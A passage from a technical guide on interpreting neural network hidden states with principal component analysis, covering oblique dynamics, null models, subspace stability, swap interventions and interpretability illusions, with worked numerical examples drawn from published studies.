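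## Large components the network may not use

Because PCA ignores the readout, a component with little variance can determine most of a network's output. Suppose the score a on PC1 has a variance of 100, the score b on PC2 has a variance of 1, and the output is

z = 0.1a + 5b

The two scores are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of z add up. PC1 contributes 0.1² × 100 = 1, and PC2 contributes 5² × 1 = 25. PC2 therefore accounts for 96 per cent of the variance of the output, although PC1 has 99 per cent of the variance of the states. On a plot with equal scales, movement along PC2 would look like a slight wobble around a line.

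For any number of components, with directions vₖ, variances λₖ and readout weights w, the rule is

Var(z) = Σₖ (w · vₖ)² λₖ

An analyst who knows the readout weights can therefore calculate each component's direct contribution to the current output exactly. But if b at the next step depends on a, PC1 can affect later outputs even with a readout weight of zero.

### Aligned and oblique dynamics

*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2024) examines when this mismatch arises in trained networks. In an aligned network, the largest components generate the output. In an oblique network, the readout direction is nearly perpendicular to the largest components. The researchers could produce either kind by setting the size of the readout weights before training.

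To see why the size matters, write the output as

z = ρ ‖w‖ ‖h‖

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the readout vector and the state, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a network has 400 units, each with an activity of about 1, so the state has a length of 20. If the readout vector has a length of 0.05, the network can produce an output of 1 only with ρ = 1, so the state must point along the readout. If the readout vector has a length of 1, then ρ must be 0.05, which is about the value for two random directions in 400 dimensions.

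A network with large readout weights could also keep ρ high and make its activity very small. Schuessler and colleagues found such solutions when they trained networks without noise, but the solutions were fragile. One network produced a sine wave from a tiny cycle of activity, and adding noise after training destroyed the cycle. When the researchers added noise during training, the activity grew and became less aligned with the readout weights.

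Large readout weights also amplify any noise along the readout direction. Training counteracts this by building a negative feedback loop that damps activity in that direction. The loop develops slowly, and in a simplified linear model each further halving of the output noise takes about eight times as many training steps. Across five tasks, the oblique networks had less noise along the readout than along random directions, while the aligned networks had more. A direction with small variance can therefore still be important, because the variance may be small only because the network damps activity along it.

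The same effect can hide a strong direction in the connections. *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025) considers a network in which a single direction dominates the connections, with a feedback strength of −10. The activity does not lie mostly along that direction. In a linear network with a steady input, feedback of that strength divides the activity along the direction by 11.

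### Outputs that turn in opposite directions

The clearest example of an oblique network comes from a task modelled on monkeys turning a hand pedal. The network's two outputs must trace a circle clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a pulse at the start. With small readout weights, the states on the first two components also turned in opposite directions in the two conditions, and these components reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.99. With large readout weights, the states on the first two components turned the same way in both conditions, although the outputs still turned in opposite directions. These two components reproduced the outputs with an R² of only 0.005, and it took eight to exceed 0.9.

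The explained variance barely reflected this difference. Four components accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the aligned network, and five did in the oblique one.

A simple trajectory shows how this can happen. Let s be 1 in one condition and −1 in the other, and let the state be

h(t) = (10 cos t, 10 sin t, s sin t)

The variances along the three axes are 50, 50 and 0.5, so the first two components account for 99.5 per cent of the total. On these two components, both conditions follow the same circle in the same direction. If the outputs are 0.1 times the first coordinate and 1 times the third, they equal cos t and s sin t, and the two conditions turn in opposite directions in the output. The large components still supply one of the two outputs in this example, whereas the top two components in the trained oblique network supplied almost nothing.

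Large readout weights make this separation possible because they let even a small component generate the whole output. The task then hardly constrains the large components, which can keep features of the random activity the network had before training. Schuessler and colleagues found that separately trained oblique networks had visibly different trajectories on the pedalling task, while aligned networks had nearly the same trajectories apart from a rotation of the axes. On a task that required storing three bits, though, the oblique networks also resembled one another.

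A small ρ doesn't establish that the output is separate from the large components. In the example with 400 units, the state could lie entirely on PC1 and still produce the full output with ρ = 0.05. It therefore helps to measure both the angle and how well the leading components reconstruct the output. In all five tasks, large readout weights increased the number of components needed to reconstruct the output much more than the number needed to explain the activity.

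According to Schuessler and colleagues, standard software starts training with large readout weights, so people who train a network to interpret it tend to get an oblique one by default.

### Alignment in brain recordings

In the original pedalling experiment, the leading components of the monkeys' motor cortex activity rotated the same way for both pedalling directions, while muscle activity rotated in opposite directions. This matches the oblique network. Schuessler and colleagues then compared several sets of recordings. They estimated readout weights by fitting hand, finger or cursor velocity to the neural activity, and calculated the correlation ρ. They also divided the number of components needed to recover the velocity by the number needed to capture 90 per cent of the neural variance.

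| Recordings | Correlation ρ | Components for velocity ÷ components for activity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedalling, two monkeys | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Pointing and maze tasks | 0.13 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Cursor control through a brain-computer interface | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.06 in the two largest datasets |

In the brain-computer interface experiments, activity was more aligned with the output, partly because the experimenters set the readout weights and usually chose directions within the span of the largest components.

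The other rows are less clear evidence of oblique dynamics than their low correlations suggest. In the pedalling simulations, the ratio in the last column was at most 2/4 for the aligned network and 8/5 for the oblique one. The monkeys' ratio of 0.7 to 0.8 falls between them. The pedalling data were also averaged over many trials. The other data came from single trials, where noise spreads the variance over more components and lowers the ratio. Schuessler and colleagues say that the recordings can be ordered by alignment but don't fall into two strongly different groups.

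### Operative dimensions

The readout formula can't rank directions by their effect on later states. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, rank directions in the recurrent weight matrix W by how much removing each one changes the network's next step. They trained networks of 100 units on two tasks: producing sine waves, and adding up one of two signals depending on context.

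If a is a direction of length 1, the matrix without it is

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

This matrix can no longer push the state along a. The analyst takes a state the network visits, runs one step from it with W and another from it with Ŵ, and measures the distance between the results. The direction that gives the largest distance is the first operative dimension at that state. Krause and colleagues repeat the search at more than 100 states along the average trajectories. They weight each direction by its effect, then use a singular value decomposition to combine the weighted directions into one ranked list.

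For directions in which W pushes the state, the search gives the same ranked list as uncentred PCA of the vectors Wr at the visited states, where r is the units' activity after the nonlinearity. Removing a direction a changes the next step by an amount proportional to |a · Wr|, which is largest when a points along Wr, the total input the units receive from one another. The method still ranks directions by size, but it measures the size of the push on the state instead of the spread of the states or the size of the weights.

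Krause and colleagues also define operative dimensions for the directions W responds to. They then rebuilt W from the leading dimensions only, and counted how many it took to bring the error to within four times that of the full network:

| Task | Largest singular directions of W | Operative directions W pushes along | Operative directions W responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a signal by context | 88 | 15 | 27 |
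| Producing sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

The large singular directions of the weight matrix W are a poor guide to what these networks need, and most of the structure in W is unnecessary for the tasks. But the "high-variance dimensions" that Krause and colleagues criticise are singular directions of the weights, so this comparison doesn't test PCA on hidden states. The hidden states had over 95 per cent of their variance in fewer than ten components, and the operative dimensions depend on which states the network visits. When the researchers searched for operative dimensions at random states instead, the resulting dimensions worked much less well.

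The experiments also show that a small change can reverse a decision. One network performed well on two of its conditions with only the first 60 singular directions of W. Adding the 61st made trials that should have ended at one choice end at the other. It changed the network's own dynamics only slightly, in the region where trials begin, but the later dynamics carried the state to the wrong endpoint. An error in a small component could have a similar effect if it occurs near a boundary between two outcomes.

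The dimensions can also show which parts of a computation share connections. In the context task, Krause and colleagues searched separately for the dimensions used in each context. The dimensions from one context barely overlapped with those from the other and could not support the task in that other context. The dimensions for the two choices overlapped much more. These findings apply to the states the network visited, so it may need other directions for inputs that lead to different states.

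### Easy features and hard features

Features of the input can also have very different variances even when a network uses them equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small feedforward network on lists of 32 binary numbers. One output had to match a single input, which is easy. Another had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard because changing any one of them reverses the answer. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs.

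Both features were equally necessary for the outputs, but in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature about 5 per cent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). On a plot of the first two components, the states formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. An analyst could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude from this plot that the network computed only the easy feature.

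The 2024 experiments suggest two main causes for the gap in variance between easy and hard features. One is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each representing different combinations of the inputs. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by every combination of the inputs relevant to it, the gap disappeared.

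Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples also had less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally had more variance.

Easy features don't always account for the most variance. In some image classifiers with connections that skip layers, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the classifiers learned colour faster. In small networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one. A feature's variance therefore depends on the architecture and training method as well as on how hard the feature is to learn.

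To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues measured the average difference between states with and without each feature, then moved the states along that difference. Moving them along one feature's direction reversed the network's answer for that feature and left the other answer unchanged, except when the movement along the hard feature's direction was very large. A much smaller movement was enough to reverse the answer for the hard feature. The output was therefore more sensitive to the hard feature even though that feature had lower variance, as with PC2 in the example at the start of this section.

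### Networks reduced to their top components

If the large components contain everything a network needs, the network should still work when the analyst discards the smaller ones. Lampinen and colleagues tried this on one of the networks with an easy and a hard feature. Keeping two components preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature was in still later components, so no fixed number is sure to be enough.

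Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reduced the hidden states between layers of GPT-2 in the same way. This made the model's predictions much worse, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 47 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
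| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Massive activations probably explain part of this. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 has about 97 per cent of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2. They also show that if PC1 has a share w₁ of the variance and the reduced states reproduce it almost exactly, the error in the remaining variance is 1 / (1 − w₁) times the reported error. This factor is about 33 for GPT-2, so keeping 99 per cent of the total variance would lose about a third of the variance outside PC1. Keeping 99.9 per cent would lose only about 3 per cent of it, but doing so still tripled the perplexity in Salfati's experiment. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different texts and may have used different layers, but it suggests that the small components matter.

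Salfati proposes measuring a direction's importance by its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it. This resembles the formula for the readout, where the sensitivity is the squared readout weight. Salfati also reports that the sensitivity is about the same in all 768 directions. By this measure, importance is then about as concentrated as the variance, so Salfati's conclusion that it is spread widely doesn't follow. The damage to the predictions is better evidence than this argument because it doesn't depend on how one defines importance.

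A reduced network can also pass a test on familiar data but fail on new data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets. To find the bracket that needs closing, a transformer compares a vector for the current position, called a query, with a vector for each earlier position, called a key. The researchers computed the largest singular directions of the second layer's keys and queries on training sequences, then removed the parts of the keys and queries that lay outside those directions.

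With only four of these directions, the reduced network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was almost perfect, but the reduced network often made different predictions. With eight directions, the reduced network also failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep, which the original handled correctly even though its training sequences had at most ten levels. The large directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but miss finer differences that the network needs for unfamiliar sequences.

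The problem also appeared in larger transformers trained on Java code. Reduced versions agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages than on Java, though agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java code. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one part of the attention mechanism reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for an unfamiliar language.

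Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations. The new data may move the keys and queries in directions that hardly vary in the training data, or the necessary features may have little variance in both datasets. Refitting the directions on both datasets together would help distinguish them. If the same number of directions then restores the predictions, the original fit missed directions that vary mainly in the new data. If it doesn't, the features probably have too little variance to be among the top directions.

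Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When the researchers forced the attention to select only the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original on deeply nested sequences. Either error would mislead someone who used the simplified network to predict the original's behavior on new inputs.

### Why variance is still a reasonable first guess

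If nothing is known about the readout, variance is the best guide. For a readout that points in a random direction among N units, (w · vₖ)² averages ‖w‖²/N for every component, so each component's expected contribution to the output variance is proportional to its own variance, λₖ. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the smaller component would contribute more for only about 6 per cent of random pairs of readout weights. Training can produce weights that are far from random, so variance is a starting point to check.

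An analyst who ignored variance and gave every component equal attention would spend most of the time on directions that don't matter. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that in the network with an easy and a hard feature, the two outputs can depend on at most two directions in the layer before them. The other directions are irrelevant to the outputs, and many contain only noise. The large components are also often useful. In the sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, for instance, the main line of states was aligned with the readout.

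The large components of an oblique network can sustain the motion that produces the output, even if a plot of them doesn't resemble the output. Schuessler and colleagues briefly pushed the states of their pedalling networks along different directions, then let the networks continue. In the oblique network, a push along the readout caused a large immediate jump in the output, but the network soon returned to its normal course. A push along the largest components caused a lasting shift in the output's timing. Across the five tasks, oblique networks were much more vulnerable in the long run to pushes along the top two components than along the readout, while aligned networks were about equally vulnerable to both.

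For a network with a linear readout, it makes sense to report each component's contribution to the output alongside its explained variance. If the network chooses between two classes, the relevant weights are the difference between the two rows of the readout matrix. In the middle layers of a language model, no single readout vector captures what later layers do with the state, so measuring a component's effect requires intervening on it.

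## Testing an interpretation of components

An interpretation of a component plot can be wrong for several reasons. The shape in the plot may come from the smoothness of the trajectories or from the search for a good axis. It may appear only in one set of runs or one network, other directions may show it equally well, or the network's computation may not depend on it. No single test detects all of these errors, so it makes sense to start with the tests that need only the recorded states, which take less work, and to intervene on the network afterwards.

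### Null models

A null model requires a claim in the form of a number. "This axis tracks the number of open brackets" could become "the largest correlation, ignoring its sign, between the number of open brackets and the scores on any of six rotated axes". The analyst computes this number for the real states and for B artificial datasets that lack the claimed relationship. If m of them equal or exceed the real value, then

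p = (m + 1) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula and notes that the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1). Getting below 0.05 therefore requires at least 20 artificial datasets.

The artificial data should keep the length, smoothness and covariance of the real states. For a long, steady run, one way to generate them is:

1. Run PCA on the real states and write each component's scores as a sum of sinusoids.
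2. Give every sinusoid a new random phase, and add them up again.
3. Multiply the new scores by the original loadings to get an artificial state matrix.

Each component keeps its variance and smoothness, and the covariance between units stays the same on average. Any link to the timing of the brackets disappears. The analyst then repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of components and the rotation, on each artificial dataset.

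In an invented example, a network reads 200 symbols, and the scores on one of six varimax axes have a correlation of 0.6 with the number of open brackets. The scores and the bracket count both change slowly, and each has a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive steps.

| Artificial data | What the analyst repeats | Matches out of 999 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket counts in shuffled order | Correlation with the chosen axis | 0 | 0.001 |
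| States with random phases | Correlation with one axis fixed in advance | 58 | 0.059 |
| States with random phases | PCA, varimax and the choice of the best axis | 301 | 0.302 |

Shuffling destroys the smoothness of the series, which makes the result look like overwhelming evidence. The correlation between two unrelated series of 200 independent values has a standard deviation of about 0.07. For series as smooth as these, it is about 0.31, so a correlation of 0.6 is not unusual, and choosing the best of six axes makes such a value more likely. The test doesn't show that the network ignores brackets. The analyst needs more data, because the 200 steps provide only about as much information for estimating this correlation as ten independent ones.

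Many short runs under different conditions need a different null model. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains why simple shuffles are inadequate for such data. A representation could look stable over time because the states change smoothly or because they vary along few dimensions. If they varied along only one direction, for instance, the representation could not change at all. Shuffling the time points preserves the number of dimensions but not the smoothness, while shuffling the conditions preserves the smoothness but not the number of dimensions.

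The surrogates described in the section on jPCA keep both properties. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* builds three types, which preserve the covariance over time, over time and units, or over time, units and stimuli. If a pattern is stronger in the data than in the first type but not the second, correlations between units may be enough to explain it.

A result can also fail to reach significance because there are too few units. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, the rotation in the neural recordings was significant against surrogate data, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle signals. A significant result from 200 units and a non-significant one from 10 therefore don't show that the two systems differ.

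Beating a null model rules out only the explanations built into that model. If the number of open brackets rises and falls with position in the sentence, an axis that tracks position could also pass the test above.

### Untrained networks

Another null model is a network with random weights, which shows how much of a result comes from the inputs and the architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social situations in a dead salmon. In its AI version of the experiment, the paper passes 300 film reviews through an untrained BERT and correlates each layer's components with whether the review is positive. Several correlations have p below 0.05, as expected without a correction for the number of tests. With 12 layers and 20 components in each, about 12 of the 240 correlations would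 fall below that threshold by chance.

Correcting for multiple tests removes those results, but it doesn't solve all such problems. In one experiment, linear probes trained to detect sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomly initialised versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The input vectors for individual words already contain much of the information, and random layers preserve a good deal of it.

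This comparison with an untrained network shows what training added, but not what the trained network uses, since it can rely on information that an untrained network would also pass on. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the states as a null model. This is useless for component plots, because the principal components rotate with the states and the scores stay the same. It can only test claims about individual units, such as the simplicity of varimax loadings.

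### Stability and principal angles

The next test is whether the components reappear in new data. The analyst can fit PCA to half of the runs and measure how much of the other half's variance those components capture. If they capture 76 per cent, and components fitted to the other half capture 80 per cent, the choice of runs made little difference to the fit.

To compare the subspaces directly, let the columns of P be perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and let the columns of Q do the same for the other. The singular values of PᵀQ are the cosines of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

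Suppose a network has four units. The first half of the runs gives PC1 = (1, 0, 0, 0) and PC2 = (0, 1, 0, 0), which are the columns of P. The second half gives PC1 = (0.576, 0.64, 0.168, 0.48) and PC2 = (−0.768, 0.48, −0.224, 0.36), which are the columns of Q. Then PᵀQ has rows (0.576, −0.768) and (0.64, 0.48). Its singular values are 0.96 and 0.8, so the principal angles between the two planes are 16 and 37 degrees. The angle between the two PC1s is 55 degrees and the angle between the two PC2s is 61 degrees. These are larger mainly because the axes have turned within the plane.

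Whether principal angles of 16 and 37 degrees show good agreement depends on the number of units. For two random subspaces of k dimensions among N units, the squared cosines of the angles add up to k²/N on average. For planes among four units, that average is 1, and the example's sum of 1.56 is not much higher. Among 1,000 units, the angles between two random planes are typically about 87 and 89 degrees, so 16 and 37 degrees would be strong agreement. The angles also don't account for variance, so a large final angle may involve a component that hardly varies.

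The units of separately trained networks don't correspond, so the analyst runs both networks on the same inputs, as for Procrustes alignment, and compares the columns of scores instead of the loadings. Canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the spaces spanned by each network's columns. The first is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of one network's scores and any weighted sum of the other's.

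*Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* uses canonical correlations to compare neural activity across animals, whose recorded neurons don't correspond to one another. For a lower bound, it aligns both randomly chosen stretches of activity from different conditions and surrogate data. Such controls are essential for smooth trajectories. The leading principal component scores of any long, high-dimensional random walk follow the same cosines, so two unrelated walks of equal length would have canonical correlations close to 1.

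Smoothness artefacts are therefore stable, and a stability test alone cannot detect them. If a pattern fails to reappear in other networks, that result is also ambiguous. The oblique networks in the previous section performed the same pedalling task with different trajectories, so an interpretation could be right for one of them and wrong for another.

### Random planes and the halting study

Reading a variable from the first two components means little if it can be read from almost any plane. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) compares component planes with random ones in a study of how a network determines when to stop. Each network reads eight symbols and an instruction to copy them two, three or four times, and must then output the copies followed by an end marker. It receives no input while copying, so its 128-unit hidden state has to carry both the symbols and the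 time left.

The leading components of the raw states mostly reflect the symbol the network is producing, so Dräger subtracted each symbol's mean state before running PCA. Dräger used 256 sequences to estimate the symbol means, the components and a linear readout of the number of steps remaining. On 512 new sequences, the readout from two components had an R² between 0.73 and 0.98 across five networks. In every network, this was higher than the R² from any of 32 random planes.

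Using separate sequences for fitting and testing rules out overfitting to particular sequences. The random planes are a weaker control. With 32 planes, the lowest possible p for any one network is 1/33, or 0.03, although the agreement of all five networks is more convincing. A random plane also holds on average only 2/128, or 1.6 per cent, of the variance, so the comparison doesn't establish that PC1 and PC2 are better than other directions with large variance. Random planes drawn within the space of the first ten components would test that.

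A further baseline uses only elapsed time, without the instruction. If all three instructions are equally common, this explains about 51 per cent of the variance in the steps remaining. All five networks exceed this, and Dräger has more direct evidence that they don't only track elapsed time. States with the same symbols and the same number of steps remaining were close together even when the original instructions differed. On average, their distance was 0.165 times the distance between states one copy apart, although the ratio reached 0.86 at the worst point.

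Dräger also trained five networks on one to six copies, and four of them learned the task. Only two of these four had the same arrangement. In the other two, states at high counts still depended substantially on the original instruction.

To test whether the number of copies left controls when the network stops, Dräger intervened between two copies, using a transformation fitted on other sequences. It moved the hidden state to where it would be with one fewer copy left, and the network then continued without further intervention.

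| Change to the state | Stops one copy early | Copied symbols correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted transformation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Average change for that point in the task | 82.9% | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Transformation fitted to shuffled targets | 45.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Transformation fitted with the mean target | 52.0% | 4.6% | 0% |

The changes in the last two rows made the network stop at the right time in about half of the runs, but they also erased the stored symbols, which measuring only the intended effect would have missed. The successful transformation could alter all 128 dimensions, so it is evidence that the state controls stopping, but not that the plotted plane does. Because every sequence had eight symbols, the results are also consistent with either a single countdown or separate records of the copy and the position within it.

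### Swapping part of a state

To test a particular subspace, the analyst can replace only the part of the state that lies inside it. Take a state h from one run and a state s from another, and let the columns of P be perpendicular unit directions that span the subspace. The new state is

h′ = h + PPᵀ(s − h)

The modified state has the scores of s inside the subspace and matches h in every perpendicular direction. The subspace doesn't have to come from PCA. A later section describes an intervention that instead uses modes of the Jacobian in a looped model.

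The interpretation should predict the effect of an intervention. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to read up to 20 items and then produce the same number of responses. If a subspace stores the current count, swapping its contents between runs should change the number of remaining responses by a known amount. They found such a count in recurrent networks, using a learned subspace, though how well it matched depended on the architecture and the task. Shallow transformers instead recomputed the count from earlier tokens at every step.

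A swap can also create a state that the network never visits. In the four-state loop from the first section, h(1) = (7, 14) has scores of 0 and 5, and h(2) = (18, 16) has scores of 10 and 0. Copying the PC1 score of h(2) into h(1) gives (15, 20), with scores of 10 and 5. Each of these scores occurs on the loop, but no state on the loop has both. From (15, 20), the network follows a larger loop that it would not otherwise follow. The analyst should check how far the new state is from the nearest ordinary one, using all the coordinates.

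Random subspaces are again a useful control, but they need to match the tested subspace in variance as well as in dimension. When the two states come from random runs, the average squared length of the change is twice the variance inside the subspace. If a plane has 60 per cent of the variance in a network of 1,000 units, a swap in it moves the state about 17 times as far as a swap in a random plane, which has only 0.2 per cent. If the random swap fails, the change may have been too small. The analyst can instead build the control from other large components or, if none are large enough, lengthen the random change to match, at the risk of producing an abnormal state.

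*Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports separate swaps of the components most correlated with a signal's frequency, the least correlated components, and random components, using equal numbers of each. In one network, transferring essentially the whole effect required swapping the 64 most correlated of the 128 components. Because that is half of all the directions, the result is poor evidence for a small frequency subspace.

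Testing the directions outside the proposed subspace also helps. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes a navigation network that normally takes about 250 steps to settle on a solution, but only 50 if it starts with the final state of a successful run. Randomising the directions ranked highest by canonical correlation removed this advantage, while randomising the lowest-ranked directions had no effect. For networks with noise, Torre and colleagues compared altered and unaltered runs with the same starting state and noise, so any difference came from the intervention.

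### A plot and interventions on the same network

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) combines component plots with interventions. The network controls an agent that has to stop in a reward zone on a track. A signal marks the zone in half of the trials, and in the others the agent has to work out its location by adding up its varying speed. On PC1 and PC2, the states formed a loop, each part of which corresponded to a part of the track.

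Hawes and Nolan then held the scores on PC1 and PC2 at fixed values throughout a trial. The agent never stopped when the values came from a part of the loop far from the reward zone, but it stopped all along the track when they came from just before the zone or inside it. This is a good control because both interventions fix the same two components and differ only in the values, so general damage to the network would not explain why the agent stops in one case and not in the other.

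Holding PC6 at zero reduced performance by 93 per cent when the signal was absent, even though PC6 accounts for only 4.1 per cent of the variance. The plot doesn't show this effect. The trajectory stayed in its usual region and the units within their usual range, so an abnormal state probably doesn't explain the drop. Performance evidently depends on PC6 being able to vary, but this doesn't reveal what PC6 represents. The agent's location was still easy to decode from the states.

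Four components were enough to track location and 15 were enough for full performance, but more than 35 were needed when speeds differed from those in training. PC3 seemed to matter only at the unfamiliar speeds, so testing an intervention only on familiar inputs would have missed its role. The effects were similar across 92 trained networks.

A failed intervention can be misleading too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies an input of 0 or 1 into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Silencing A doesn't change the output, because B is sufficient, but setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such redundancy among the main risks of swapping states, along with abnormal states, variables that move together and narrow test data.

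### Success through a dormant pathway

A swap can produce exactly the predicted output even though the network doesn't normally use the swapped direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

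Suppose we now swap the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and the new state is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in an ordinary run with x = 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. The difference between the runs in the first unit has activated the second unit, which is inactive in every ordinary run.

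Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model's task is to name Mary as the recipient in a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives something away. They searched for directions along which a swap would make the model answer "John", first in the hidden units of a feed-forward layer and then in the residual stream. To detect dormant pathways, they removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computation and swapped along the rest.

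| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ineffective part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ineffective part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Preference here means the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one, so a fall of more than 100 per cent means the model on average prefers the wrong name. The direction in the feed-forward layer lost most of its effect in the test, and swapping the whole layer didn't reduce the preference at all. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

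Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard such effects as facts about representations spread over many units, and argue that the test also rejects good directions. In the small network, they remove the ineffective part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

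That result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If we first rescale it to length 1, as the swap formula requires, the output is 5 and the good direction passes, but so does the misleading one. The network has only one output, so only one direction affects it, and both directions reduce to that one. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has 768 outputs, so the test is more informative there.

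Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The direction in the feed-forward layer reversed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that shifts the log-odds by half is important even if it rarely reverses the answer alone. But a percentage fall can exaggerate a tiny change. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by 50 per cent and the answer stays the same. Both the share of answers reversed and the percentage fall in preference are therefore worth reporting. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction needs testing on other pairs.

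For interpreting a trajectory, the name matters less than whether the part of the direction that causes the effect varies in ordinary runs. If that part doesn't vary, the swap shows something the network could do, but not how it produced the trajectory.

PCA is less prone to this problem than a search for effective directions, because it doesn't use the output. But a small error in a component can have the same result. Suppose two states differ by 20 along a direction that doesn't affect the output, and the estimated component is tilted 5 degrees towards a dormant direction. A swap then moves the state by about 1.7 along the dormant direction. If the readout weight along that direction is 5, the output changes by almost 9. Repeating the swap with components fitted to other runs would reveal the error, because the effect would change with the tilt.

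### What to report with a component plot

A reader can judge a plot and its interpretation only if the report includes:

- **The states:** the network, the inputs, the layers or steps, the number of runs, any states left out, and how the analyst centred and scaled the data.
- **The axes:** each plotted component's share of the variance, the number of components kept, any rotation and its criterion, and how many axes or pairs the analyst examined before choosing these.
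- **The claim as a number:** its value on data not used for fitting, the properties that the null model preserves, the number of artificial datasets, and which steps of the analysis were repeated on them.
- **Stability:** the variance captured in new runs, the principal angles with a random baseline, and the results for every trained network, including those that don't fit the interpretation.
- **Interventions:** the formula, the size of the change compared with ordinary variation, the effect of matched controls, and any damage to behaviour that should have stayed the same.
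- **The scope:** whether the claim is about the shape of the states, the information in them or the way the network computes, and which other explanations the tests leave open.

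## A small network read in components and in neurons

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of very small trained networks, published as a challenge to explain a network completely. One of them is a good test of component plots. The post introducing the collection explains part of this network neuron by neuron, and Martin Keane, a commenter, analysed its hidden states with PCA.

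### The task and the network

The network reads ten numbers, one per step, and must then give the position (0 to 9) of the second largest. It also has to keep track of the largest, because when a new largest number arrives, the old one becomes the second largest.

It has 16 hidden units, all starting at zero, and the update is

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + U x(t))

After the tenth number, a readout matrix turns the hidden state into ten outputs, one per position, and the position with the largest output is the network's answer. U has 16 weights, W has 256 and the readout has 160, for a total of 432 parameters. On numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

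### A spiral and an offset

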